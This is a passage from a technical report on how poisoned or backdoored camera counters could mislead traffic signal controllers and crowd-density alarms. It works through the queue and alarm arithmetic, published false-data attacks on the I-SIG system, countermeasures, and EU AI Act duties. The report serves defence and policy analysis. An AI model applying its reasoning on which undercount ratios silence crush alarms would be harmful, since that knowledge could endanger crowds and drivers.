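The queue settles at about 51 vehicles (20/0.39), of which the counter reports 20. The light is then green for 40 seconds, as it would be with an accurate count, and 20 vehicles get through in each cycle. The 31 vehicles left after every green add about 1.6 cycles to each driver's wait, or 140 seconds if a cycle lasts 90 seconds. Without rain, the same counter reported 94% of the vehicles, which would add only about 6 seconds.

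If the maximum green were shorter than 40 seconds, the queue would keep growing with or without an attack. The camera's view is a more serious limit. At 6.56 metres per queued vehicle, the figure used in the software that Chen and colleagues studied, 51 vehicles would stretch back about 335 metres. Shen, Wan and colleagues put the effective range of traffic cameras at about 100 metres in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. If a camera had an unusually long view and could see 40 vehicles, an accurate counter would work well, but the poisoned one would never report more than 15.6, so the queue would keep growing by at least four vehicles per cycle.

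#### Other ways to set the green

Some controllers divide a fixed-length cycle between the approaches in proportion to their vehicle counts. If an error changes every count by the same ratio, the green times stay the same. For example, counts of 20 and 10 might become 7.8 and 3.9, which is still two to one. A backdoor triggered by rain might therefore have no effect on such a controller, since rain falls on the whole junction. A trigger in front of only one camera would take green time from that approach and give it to the others.

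A controller can also respond to changes in a reading. Oza, Foruhandeh and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Traffic Lights*, studied one that uses loops, which are coils of wire under the road that sense vehicles above them. The reading is the loop's occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is over it:

new green = old green × (1 + f × change in occupancy),

with f set to 0.7 in one test. If a camera supplied this reading and a trigger lowered it from 50% to 20%, a 40-second green would shrink to 31.6 seconds. It would shrink no further while the reading stayed at 20%, because the change would then be zero.

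Oza and colleagues simulated an attacker who records the loop's readings and replays the lowest one. At one four-way junction, the queue grew until standing vehicles covered the loop, but they don't report the added delay. They write that the attack can eventually reduce the green time to zero, but their formula seems to compare each replayed reading with the true reading before it. A controller that received only the replayed value would register one drop and then no change, and an enforced minimum green would keep the green time above zero in any case.

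### Attacks that falsify live data

The replay attack and the others that researchers have tested on signals are all false-data attacks. These studies therefore measure only how false readings cause delays. They provide no evidence that poisoning a model's training data could produce the same readings.

Chen and colleagues attacked I-SIG, a traffic signal control system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and I-SIG looks for the signal plan with the lowest total delay. I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions. The attacker knows the software and controls one vehicle, perhaps parked nearby, which broadcasts a false position and speed under its own valid digital certificate.

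When every vehicle broadcasts, the attack exploits the limited computing power at the roadside, because of which I-SIG normally plans only two stages ahead and gives each phase one green. If the attacker's vehicle reports that it will arrive very late, I-SIG may hold the green for it while real vehicles wait on other approaches. With five stages, I-SIG can serve the late vehicle in the phase's next green instead.

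If fewer than 95% of vehicles broadcast, I-SIG also estimates where the others are. It assumes that a queue fills each lane up to the farthest stopped vehicle that broadcasts. One false report of a stopped vehicle 300 metres back can therefore create an imaginary queue of about 45 vehicles.

Chen and colleagues simulated both attacks on a map of a real junction, using traffic volumes they had counted there for an hour one afternoon. They ran each setting three times. The table shows the average increase in total delay.

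| Vehicles that broadcast | Two-stage planning | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Five-stage planning almost stopped the attack when every vehicle broadcast, but it did worst when some vehicles did not broadcast. This planning lets I-SIG delay the same vehicles repeatedly, so the effects of the imaginary queue build up. Left-turn lanes overflowed and blocked the lanes beside them. On one approach, 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

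A poisoned vehicle counter could do less damage than this attack, because a backdoor's errors depend on its training and on what the camera sees. The attacker here tries out several false reports on a laptop before each new signal plan and sends the most harmful one. But a poisoned counter could also do more damage, because it can erase vehicles as well as add them, and this attacker can only add them. The results show that a small error can have a large effect if it concerns the vehicle on which the plan depends, so a detector that invents one car at the back of a lane might do more harm than one that misses several in the middle.

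Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who was not given the control logic of the two-stage version of I-SIG. The attacker observed vehicle broadcasts and signal timings, then trained decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules, to predict the green times. The trees imitated I-SIG well. When they controlled a simulated four-way junction, total delay was only 1.5% higher than under I-SIG. The attacker then used the trees to choose false broadcasts. One false vehicle per signal plan raised total delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%.

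This is much less than the 66.7% that one vehicle caused when the attacker knew the software. Not knowing the software may explain part of the gap, but the junctions and traffic also differed. Huang and colleagues' attacker looked for the largest change in green times, which does not necessarily cause the longest delay.

### Fixed-time plans

Errors in a fixed-time plan can be worse because the plan doesn't respond when a queue grows. In the model that Ghafouri and colleagues used, the planner finds the smallest share of green time, λ, that satisfies

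λ × capacity ≥ reported flow

for every movement. Suppose 600 vehicles per hour use a lane that could carry 1,800 if its light were always green. They need a third of the time. At a ratio of 0.39, the planner would receive a count of 234 and allow 13%, so 366 vehicles would join the queue every hour. In the earlier example, a longer queue raised the reported count and the green time with it. Here nothing corrects the error until the traffic drops or somebody changes the plan.

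The trigger would need to be present only while the agency collects its counts. If the trigger were rain and it rained during the survey, the signal plan based on the false counts would also run on dry days. Ample spare green time in the plan would lessen the effect, and an engineer who visited the junction would probably notice the queue.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their model to 15 junctions in Nashville that handle about 15,000 vehicles per hour. They assumed an attacker who knows the network and the planning method and can falsify the readings of a limited number of flow sensors. By falsifying the readings of about 21 sensors, a fifth of the total, the attacker could make queues grow by up to 4,000 vehicles per hour. That is more than a quarter of the traffic, but it measures queue growth, so it isn't comparable with the percentages for I-SIG. The researchers had no data for some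 of the flows, so they estimated these from neighbouring lanes.

### Poisoning a transport model's training data

Some transport researchers have studied the first half of the chain, though not for cameras. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, describe an attacker who decides in advance what the finished model should be. The attacker then looks for small changes to the training data that make training produce it:

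minimise |S(x) − y*|, subject to ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ,

where x̄ is the original data, x the altered data, S(x) the model that results from training on x, y* the model the attacker wants, and δ the largest change allowed.

Attackers usually solve such problems by calculating how the trained model responds to a tiny change in each data point. This is difficult with many transport models because they include fixed limits, such as a maximum green time. At a limit, the model may respond differently to an increase in a value than to a decrease, so there is no single slope. Wang and colleagues calculate the slope separately for each direction. At each step, they alter one influential data point in the direction that brings the model closer to the target.

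One test of the method used a classifier that predicts whether a driver will change lanes. The classifier uses the vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and separates the two outcomes with a straight line. Before the attack, the two inputs had weights of −7.64 and −13.34, and the goal was to make them equal. Slight changes to four data points were enough. An older method based on ordinary gradients stopped before reaching the target.

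Wang and colleagues used vehicle trajectories recorded ten times a second on a US highway, not video. They report the new position of the line but not how many lane changes the altered classifier got wrong, so the effect on traffic is unknown. They also assume the attacker knows all the training data and the model. They prove that the method reaches its target by assuming that training has a single best solution, which is generally untrue of the neural networks that process camera images.

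#### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have connected a poisoned camera model to a signal controller. One obstacle is that traffic simulators normally pass vehicle positions straight to the control software, while a camera-based counter needs images. A researcher could have the simulator render the view from a roadside camera, add the trigger to those images, and use the counter's output to set the green times. Simulating the same hour of traffic with a poisoned and an unpoisoned counter would then measure the delay caused by the poisoning.

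A simpler test could leave out the images and replace the constant 0.39 with the errors a poisoned counter made on individual TRANCOS pictures. This would show whether the queue still settles when the ratio changes from cycle to cycle. It would not show how the counter behaves when a queue grows longer than any in its training data.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

Chen and colleagues suggest checking vehicle broadcasts against the loops that many junctions already have at the stop line. The same loops could check a camera, but comparing totals may not be enough. In the queue example, the camera reports 7.8 vehicles, the controller gives them 15.6 seconds of green, and the loop counts 7.8 vehicles crossing the line, so the two sensors agree in every cycle while the queue grows. The loop would reveal the problem only if the software also checked whether a vehicle was still standing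 on it when the light turned red. A second loop further back would help more, since arrivals minus departures gives the true change in the queue.

Counts from neighbouring junctions offer another check, because vehicles that leave one junction should soon reach the next. If one camera reports 20 vehicles leaving and the next reports 8 arriving, one of them is probably wrong. But if both cameras run the same poisoned model and it is raining at both junctions, their counts agree at about 8. Ghafouri and colleagues' attacker also passes this check, because the false flow into each road must equal the false flow out. A radar unit or a loop is a better check than another camera with the same software, since it doesn't depend on the same training data.

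Oza and colleagues propose an alarm for sudden changes in a reading. It could catch a trigger that appears abruptly, such as a sign held up in front of the camera. Rain that thickens gradually might not set it off, and neither would a trigger present from the first day.

#### When the camera is the trusted sensor

Shen and colleagues use roadside cameras to detect the attacks on I-SIG. Their software compares the position each vehicle broadcasts with what the cameras see. For vehicles beyond the cameras' range, it estimates a plausible position from the vehicle in front, since drivers tend to keep a gap that depends on their speed. It then recalculates the signal plan without each of the five most suspicious vehicles in turn. If leaving one out reduces the total delay by enough, the software flags that vehicle.

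In simulations, the detection software caught at least 95% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 7% of normal signal plans. A simulated run of a little over an hour had about 70 to 140 plans, so an operator could expect roughly five to ten false alarms in that time. The software made no errors when every vehicle broadcast.

These results depend on cameras that have not been tampered with. Shen and colleagues first assumed perfect detection, then added random errors up to three times the normal size, which had little effect on the results. But a backdoor's errors are not random. If a poisoned detector consistently missed a particular car, the car's genuine broadcasts would conflict with the camera data, and the software might treat its driver as the attacker.

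The operator can also use the broadcasts to check the camera. If 10 of 20 waiting vehicles broadcast their positions and the camera counts 8, it must have missed some. If only 5 broadcast, the totals don't conflict, so the operator would have to match each broadcast to a box in the image. This is possible with an object detector but not with a density-map counter.

#### Where to put trusted sensors

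An agency that can't afford a second sensor at every junction has to choose where to put the extra sensors. Yu, Thorpe and colleagues study this choice in *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (2024), for a system that directs drivers along different routes. Despite the title, their attacker falsifies live traffic volumes, not training data. They used a model of the road network in Anaheim, California, with 914 road links in 27 postcode areas, and considered one possible attack for each area.

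Most of the attacks made little difference to the best routes, so the planner did not need to distinguish between them. Trusted sensors in five well-chosen areas made travel almost as efficient as possible, while sensors in five random areas sometimes left it much less efficient. But the planner had a full list of the possible attacks in advance, and the test had only eight routes. As printed, the attacks add about 30 times a road's capacity to its reported traffic, which a basic plausibility check would reject.

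Ghafouri and colleagues recommend first securing the sensors that appear most often in the worst attacks. In Nashville, one traffic movement at the corner of Charlotte Avenue and 8th Avenue appeared in 98% of them, and five of the eight most frequent targets were on 8th Avenue. An agency could start by adding loop detectors or radar at those junctions, but its planning software would need to compare the new readings with the camera counts before calculating a signal plan.

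## Effects of false crowd counts on crowd management

A crowd count, unlike a vehicle count at a junction, usually goes to a control room, where staff can look at the video and dismiss a false alarm. A missing alarm is harder to correct because staff may be responsible for hundreds of cameras.

### Density and flow

Crowd managers mainly watch density, D, the number of people per square metre, and flow, Q, the number who pass each second through every metre of a route's width. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008) relates the two through walking speed, V, which falls as density rises:

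Q = D × V(D).

One speed curve it cites, fitted to measurements of pedestrians, is

V(D) = 1.34 × (1 − exp[−1.913 × (1/D − 1/5.4)]) metres per second.

| People per m² | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Flow (people per second per metre) | 1.06 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

On this curve, an exit five metres wide lets out about six people per second at 2 per m², but only about three at 4 per m². If five people per second keep arriving, the area can still empty at the lower density but gains nearly two people every second at the higher one. Managers therefore try to act early, by holding new arrivals at the entrances or diverting them to an emptier street, because people can leave only slowly once the area is dangerous.

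A false count can make a diversion harmful. Suppose one street holds 3 people per m² and a second holds 4, but a poisoned counter reports 1 for the second. A manager who trusts the readings will send people into the more crowded street.

Real crowds keep moving above 5.4 people per m², the density at which the curve predicts they stop. *Crowd turbulence* (2007) measured an average speed of 18 metres per minute at 6 per m². At local densities of 7 per m² or more, bodies press against each other and people partly lose control of their own movement. Stop-and-go waves can then pass through the crowd for up to 20 minutes. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* quotes the crowd-safety researcher John Fruin, who wrote that a crowd at about 7 per m² "becomes almost a fluid mass". Some collective motion starts at lower densities. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) reports that in the square at Pamplona's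 San Fermín festival, hundreds of people begin to sway together in circles above about 4 per m².

An accurate average density can still hide a dangerous spot, since *Crowd turbulence* found local densities of 9 or more in crowds that averaged 6. Changes in a crowd's movement can also warn of danger. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* reports that in the disaster near Mecca on 12 January 2006, the crowd's motion became turbulent about 10 minutes before the accident began. The flow had dropped below a critical level more than 30 minutes before the accident, so a control room with correct readings might have had half an hour to act.

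### Seoul's crowd cameras

A crush in a narrow alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, killed 159 people in October 2022. The city has since installed 1,094 cameras that estimate crowd density, according to *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리* (김, 2026). For Halloween 2026, it focused on the 361 cameras in 14 busy areas. When density reaches 5 to 6 people per m², the system automatically alerts the city, district, police and fire service control rooms.

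In response, trains can skip Itaewon and other stations, according to Lee's *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures* (2026). Police can direct pedestrians and restrict entry, according to The Korea Times' *Police to deploy 7,800 personnel nationwide for crowd safety during Halloween* (2026).

The control rooms also have sources other than the cameras. The city estimates the population of each area from mobile phone masts, and drones send live video of bottlenecks. *Yongsan to deploy 2,550 personnel in Itaewon* (Jhoo, 2026) describes a four-stage index in which Itaewon's district office combines its cameras with the phone data, subway arrivals, a local map and the interior ministry's crowd alerts. Staff look at the live video if the density passes any threshold.

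Other systems use different thresholds. Smart City Korea (2022) describes a manual from Mapo, the district that includes the Hongdae nightlife area, and The Asia Business Daily describes public signs around Gangnam Station. The last row of the table gives a common setting from the Paris trial discussed below.

| System | People per m² | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mapo manual | 2–3 | Staff watch the cameras more closely |
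| Mapo manual | 4–5 | A standby team goes out, and the district informs police and fire services |
| Gangnam signs | Up to 2 | Green, "Smooth Walking" |
| Gangnam signs | 3–4 | Yellow, "Slightly Crowded" |
| Gangnam signs | 5 or more | Red, "Very Crowded", with loudspeaker announcements |
| Seoul, Halloween 2026 | 5–6 | Automatic alert to four kinds of control room |
| Paris, 2024 | Above 5, with more than 10 people | Alert to a video operator |

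### The Maha Kumbh and newer systems

The Maha Kumbh, a Hindu pilgrimage festival held in Prayagraj in early 2025, had a much larger operation. The Tribune's *AI based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Maha Kumbh* reports that there were about 2,750 cameras, and that about 250 of them used AI to measure density at the bathing places and the number of people entering per minute. ThePrint's *No more 'guesstimates'* reports that more than 400 people worked in each of four control centres, with over 60,000 personnel on the ground.

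A crush at the Kumbh Mela on 29 January killed at least 30 people and injured more than 90, even though the festival was using AI to count the crowd. There is no evidence that anyone had tampered with the counts. Even an accurate alarm can come too late, or come when staff have no safe way to move people. An official told Gulf News (*India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela*) that the festival's alarm threshold was higher than those of similar systems abroad, which leaves less time to respond.

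Amar Ujala's *दिल्ली मेट्रो* (2026) reports plans for cameras that flag crowding at 76 Delhi Metro stations. The operator of Seoul World Cup Stadium plans to combine AI cameras with LiDAR, which maps a space with laser pulses. According to *Seoul to deploy AI technology to monitor expressways crowded stadiums*, that system will automatically display evacuation warnings on the scoreboards if it detects a dangerous bottleneck. A false count there could cause people to start evacuating before anyone has checked the video.

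### Ordinary errors at the Paris Olympics

The best public record of how such systems perform without an attack comes from France, which tested AI video analysis on about 800 cameras in 2024. The French government site Vie publique published an independent committee's evaluation of the test. By law, the software could only flag events, not decide how to respond. At RATP, which runs the Paris metro, operators in a separate room checked each alert, using neighbouring cameras if needed. They passed credible alerts to a security control room, where staff decided whether to send a team.

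| Operator and event | Correct density alerts | False density alerts | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 12% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 | 10% |
| SNCF (national railway), Olympics | 5 | 0 | 0% |

These figures are good, but they don't include missed crowds, the most important error here. Finding those requires someone to watch the video independently of the software, which the operators rarely did. The share of false alerts would be 12% however many dangerously dense moments RATP's cameras filmed. If they filmed 400, the 305 correct alerts were a good result, but if they filmed 3,000, the software missed about nine out of ten.

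It was also normal for operators to receive no density alerts. They often set the density threshold high to avoid unnecessary alerts, and the committee says this is why there were none at the Cannes film festival. After crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked why it had received no alert and found that none of the cameras set up for density could have detected the problem. If a counter had been poisoned to undercount, its operator would have had little reason to find the lack of alerts strange.

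Ordinary counting errors can also resemble those caused by poisoning. The software sometimes had trouble counting people standing very close together, and dense crowds hid some people from view. Technicians had calibrated the system in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Games disrupted some types of detection so much that operators temporarily switched off certain cameras.

The committee found that density alerts had led to no interventions, which suggests that staff on site would have reacted to a serious problem without them. The Olympics had exceptionally many police and stewards, so this is weaker evidence about an ordinary Saturday night. The French Senate later judged the results too limited to justify either keeping or dropping the system.

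### An alarm that can't sound

In a 500 m² square, an alarm set at 4 people per m² goes off when the system counts 2,000 people. The true number of people at that point is 2,000 divided by the manipulation ratio. The table uses average ratios from the rain experiments on crowd counters, plus one ratio chosen so that the alarm goes off only when the true density reaches 7 people per m².

| Counter | Ratio | People present when the alarm sounds | People per m² |
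|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Poisoned to undercount | 0.24 | 8,333 | 16.7 |
| Invented milder undercount | 0.57 | 3,500 | 7 |
| Unpoisoned SFANet in the rain overlay | 0.78 | 2,560 | 5.1 |
| Unpoisoned CSRNet in the rain overlay | 1.25 | 1,600 | 3.2 |
| Poisoned to overcount | 1.38 | 1,450 | 2.9 |

At a ratio of 0.24, the alarm would sound only if about 8,300 people were in the square. Judging by the area that human bodies cover, only about 11 people can fit into a square metre, so the square could hold at most 5,500. Even with that many people, the counter would report 1,320, or 2.6 per m², so the alarm would never sound.

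At 7 people per m², the density at which Fruin compares a crowd to a fluid, the counter would show 1.7. A sign like those at Gangnam Station would be green, the signal to keep walking. Trains would keep stopping at the nearest station, and managers might send stewards to a square that was busier only in the counts. If the crowd grew by 50 people per minute, an alarm based on accurate counts would sound 30 minutes before the density reached 7, leaving enough time to close an entrance and let people leave.

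A less extreme ratio is enough for an attacker. Any ratio below about 0.36 (4/11) silences the alarm completely, and a ratio of 0.57 delays it until the density reaches 7 people per m². With an alert at 5 per m², as in Seoul, a ratio of 0.71 would cause the same delay. A higher threshold therefore makes a system easier to disable, because a smaller undercount uses up the remaining safety margin.

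The 0.24 is an average from laboratory tests. On denser photographs the ratio was 0.29, so the true density would still have to reach an impossible 13.8 people per m² to set off the alarm. But the ratio varies from frame to frame. If it rose briefly to 0.6 when the true density was 7, the counter would report 4.2 and set off the alarm. An attacker could not be sure that the alarm would stay off all evening, especially if a single high reading triggers it.

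### An alarm that sounds too soon

At a ratio of 1.38, the alarm sounds at about 1,450 people, or 2.9 per m². An operator who checked the video would see a busy but moving crowd and could cancel the alert. The harm is greater if the response is automatic or the operator trusts the number. Closing an entrance holds people outside it, perhaps in a narrower space. If 100 people per minute arrive at a closed gate with a 60 m² approach, the approach reaches 5 people per m² in three minutes, denser than the square was.

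Much of this error could occur without an attack, since the unpoisoned CSRNet's alarm would sound at 1,600 people in the same rain overlay. Poisoning moves the alarm forward by another 150 people, or three minutes if the crowd grows by 50 people per minute. An operator who saw only the alarms could hardly tell the poisoned counter from the unpoisoned one.

Too many false alarms also make operators lose trust in the software, according to the committee's report on Vie publique. During the Cannes festival, the city's system produced 37,194 alerts of all kinds. Staff managed to process 25,639 of them, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene. For later events, the city raised the alert thresholds, and staff found the system much more manageable.

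That was sensible in Cannes, but the same response to a poisoned counter could be dangerous. Suppose the operator of the square raises the threshold from 4 to 5.5 people per m² because the alarm keeps sounding too early on wet nights. The alarm then sounds at the right time in the rain, but on dry nights, when the counter is accurate, it doesn't sound until the square holds 5.5 people per m². The attacker would have delayed the alarm without making the counter report too few people.

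### Checks on the count

Where cameras already overlap, comparing their counts is the cheapest check. This helps if the trigger is a T-shirt or a sign that only one camera can see. If the trigger is rain, the cameras fail together, as do cameras at neighbouring junctions that run the same model. Cameras from another supplier may do no better if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned dataset. LiDAR is more independent, although heavy rain can interfere with its laser pulses and its counting software may need its own training data.

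Phone data don't depend on video, but they cover large areas. On Halloween 2026 the city estimated that Hongdae held between 120,000 and 125,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *Up to 125,000 gather in Seoul's Hongdae area on Halloween* (2026). That range spans 5,000 people, two and a half times the crowd that would set off the alarm in the example. Phone data can show that a district is filling up, but a dangerous crowd in one alley would hardly change the estimate.

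Ticket gates give a better total for a closed venue, though not for each part of it, and a small error in counting exits can cause a much larger error in the number of people thought to be inside. If 20,000 people enter and 18,000 leave, 2,000 remain. If the gates miss 2% of the exits, they will record 17,640, and the estimate of the remaining crowd will be 2,360, or 18% too high. Open streets have no gates, and counts of subway arrivals leave out everyone who comes on foot or by bus.

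Having several sources helps only if a false count can't override the others. Suppose the true density is 4 people per m², a second source measures it correctly, and the poisoned counter reports about 1. Averaging the two gives about 2.5, which is below the alarm threshold. Taking the higher value gives 4 and triggers the alarm, but this method also lets any source that overcounts cause false alarms.

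*내달 1일까지 핼러윈 '4대 핫플' 비상…용산구 2550명‧마포구 325명 투입* (박, 2026) reports that staff use the AI cameras to check the scene when the ministry's system raises an alert. A poisoned counter could therefore lead them to dismiss a correct warning if they read only the density beside the picture. They would see the crowd if they looked at the picture itself.

Walking speed provides a check on the count that needs no second sensor. Software can estimate speed from how patterns in the image move between frames, without counting anyone. On the curve above, people at 4 per m² move at 0.16 metres per second. A counter with a ratio of 0.24 would report just under 1 per m², a density at which people should walk at about 1.1 metres per second. A low count on a street where people are barely moving is therefore worth investigating. This check would not work for a concert audience, which stands still at any density.

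Operators can also test a camera directly. The French committee wanted staff to stage events to see whether the software detected them, and a small crowd is easy to stage. Twelve volunteers in a marked area of 2 m² make a density of 6 per m², enough to set off an alert at the common Paris setting. A counter with a ratio of 0.24 would report about three people. The volunteers would have to repeat the test in rain and after dark, and a test with a dozen people can't show how the counter handles thousands.

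Stewards are the most independent check on the counts, since they can feel the crowd tighten and hear people call for help. But each steward sees only a small part of the crowd, and those at the back may not know about pressure at the front. Managers may have used the false counts to decide where to send stewards. On a wet night, rain could trigger the backdoor in every outdoor camera, ground the drones and make it harder for stewards to see, while the phone data still showed only that the district was busy. Stewards would then need the authority to close an entrance without waiting for an alert from the control room.

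## Legal duties and official guidance on training-data security

An operator can check a camera's counts against other sensors, but the supplier is better placed to keep poisoned data out of the model. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require some suppliers to try to prevent data poisoning, which it names explicitly. This duty starts in December 2027 and does not cover many traffic and crowd systems.

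### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The relevant paragraph, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). Deleting dots from an annotation file would be data poisoning, and planting a backdoor in downloaded starting weights would be model poisoning.

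A manipulated update from a federated learning partner is harder to classify. NIST's 2025 taxonomy treats it as model poisoning, but an update is not a pre-trained component. The same paragraph also mentions "model flaws", which might cover it.

The phrase "where appropriate" gives suppliers wide discretion over which measures to take. A supplier could count screening its images for pasted patches as its measure, but that would miss a person in a cartoon T-shirt whose bounding box is missing. Suppliers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They will presumably give accuracy on clean inputs, which is almost no help in detecting a backdoor.

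A buyer may not need to prove an attack, because Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unwanted changes in a model's output can have adversarial or ordinary causes. A vehicle counter classed as high-risk that reported only a quarter of the vehicles whenever it rained would arguably breach the article whether or not an attack caused the error.

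Article 10 of the Act may be more useful against false labels. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect and label training data, and to consider where the data came from.

### Which camera systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples, several of which involve cameras or traffic. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm points out in *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

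| System | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly | High-risk, if the operator is a "critical entity" |
| Analyses traffic flow but does not directly trigger changes | Not high-risk |
| Guards the perimeter of an electricity site with cameras | High-risk, if the operator is a "critical entity" |
| Reads the mood of a concert audience from faces, voices and movements | High-risk, as emotion recognition |

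A critical entity is an organisation that a member state has identified as providing an essential service. The state does not have to tell suppliers which organisations these are, so a company selling a vehicle counter may not know whether its customer is one. The Commission says the customer can require compliance in its tender without giving the reason.

The legal distinction between controlling traffic lights and analysing traffic is a poor guide to potential harm. If an engineer uses a camera's counts to calculate a fixed-time signal plan, the counting software appears to be an analytics platform and probably falls outside the duties that apply to control software. Yet a false count can do more lasting damage in a fixed-time plan than in a controller that responds to current traffic.

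Even the traffic-light example is less certain now, because Annex III covers road-traffic systems only if they are "safety components", and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of that term in July 2026, two months after the Commission published its draft. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The regulation's preamble excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as efficiency or performance optimisation. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the transport-sector body ERTICO describes the definition as narrowed.

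A supplier who sells adaptive signals only as a way to cut delay could therefore claim that they have no safety function. A regulator could reply that the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. The supplier might then point to the monitoring units that prevent conflicting traffic streams from getting a green light at the same time, since the draft tells assessors to take backup systems into account. I-SIG, the signal system that vehicle broadcasts can mislead, would raise this dispute if a European city bought it.

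Crowd counters are less clearly high-risk. Annex III's infrastructure entry covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not public squares or festivals. Counting people also doesn't require identifying them or reading their emotions. A concert camera used to detect aggression would therefore be high-risk, while one used to warn of a crush seems not to be, although a missed crush could kill far more people.

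An anomaly detector could count as emotion recognition, depending on what it detects. The draft includes police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture", because they infer anger from the way a person moves, but it excludes systems that only detect visible movements. Software that flags a punch after it lands might therefore not be covered by the rules that apply to software that predicts one.

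### Who carries the duty

Article 15 binds the provider, which is whoever develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, which is the agency that uses the system, mainly has to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways a deployer can become a provider: selling the system under its own brand, modifying it substantially, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. A road agency that buys an analytics platform and uses its counts to control traffic signals would be repurposing it for a high-risk use. Fine-tuning a bought detector on local footage might count as a substantial modification if the supplier had not planned for it. As a provider, the agency would be responsible for poisoning even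 in training images it had never seen.

Four agencies that train an anomaly detector together would have to decide which of them is the provider. If each puts the shared model into service under its own name, all four may be providers, which would make three of them responsible for data that the fourth won't let them see.

The duty extends only partly to suppliers. The Act requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, but it exempts most tools and components released under free and open-source licences. Many detectors are built from such components, and a public dataset has no vendor to sign an agreement.

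### Dates and the missing standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products, such as toys and lifts, that other EU safety laws regulate. As of December 2026, therefore, suppliers of camera systems are not yet legally required to meet Article 15.

Some systems will remain exempt from the EU AI Act's new requirements for years after its cut-off date. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a system before that date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The 2024 text gave providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as road agencies and police, until 2 August 2030 to comply. The preamble does not settle whether retraining on new data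 counts as a significant design change. If it does, a supplier that retrains an old counting system to remove a backdoor takes on all the new obligations, which it would not face if it left the system alone.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Without such a standard, each supplier has to work out which measures against poisoning are "appropriate". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

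The draft cybersecurity standard is numbered prEN 18282. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, its scope repeats Article 15's wording on data and model poisoning, and the standard will provide objective criteria for judging technical solutions. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) entry lists a public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two standards bodies, decided to skip the usual formal vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry is positive. If the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry go into the next version, so the first edition might be published with a gap in the poisoning tests that a reviewer had already reported.

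### Guidance from security agencies

The most specific official advice is voluntary outside the EU, and also inside it until 2027. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued *AI Data Security*. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance on AI Data* (2025) summarises the guidance's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (gradual change in the data a model receives).

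ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten recommended practices. The most relevant to poisoning are using reliable and accurate sources, protecting data in storage and transport, signing trusted revisions, restricting access, and continually reassessing risks. The list also includes encryption and secure deletion, which protect the data's confidentiality more than its integrity. The Australian Signals Directorate's version (2025) also recommends tracking provenance, the record of where data came from.

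In December 2025, agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, which includes signal controllers but mostly excludes crowd-density displays. The guidance warns of model drift and of AI that bypasses safety processes. It also recommends that operators keep people overseeing the AI and include AI failures in their incident plans. For a junction, that could mean returning to a fixed-time plan when camera and road-sensor data conflict. This would limit the harm from a false count whatever its cause, including false-data attacks that training-data security can't prevent.

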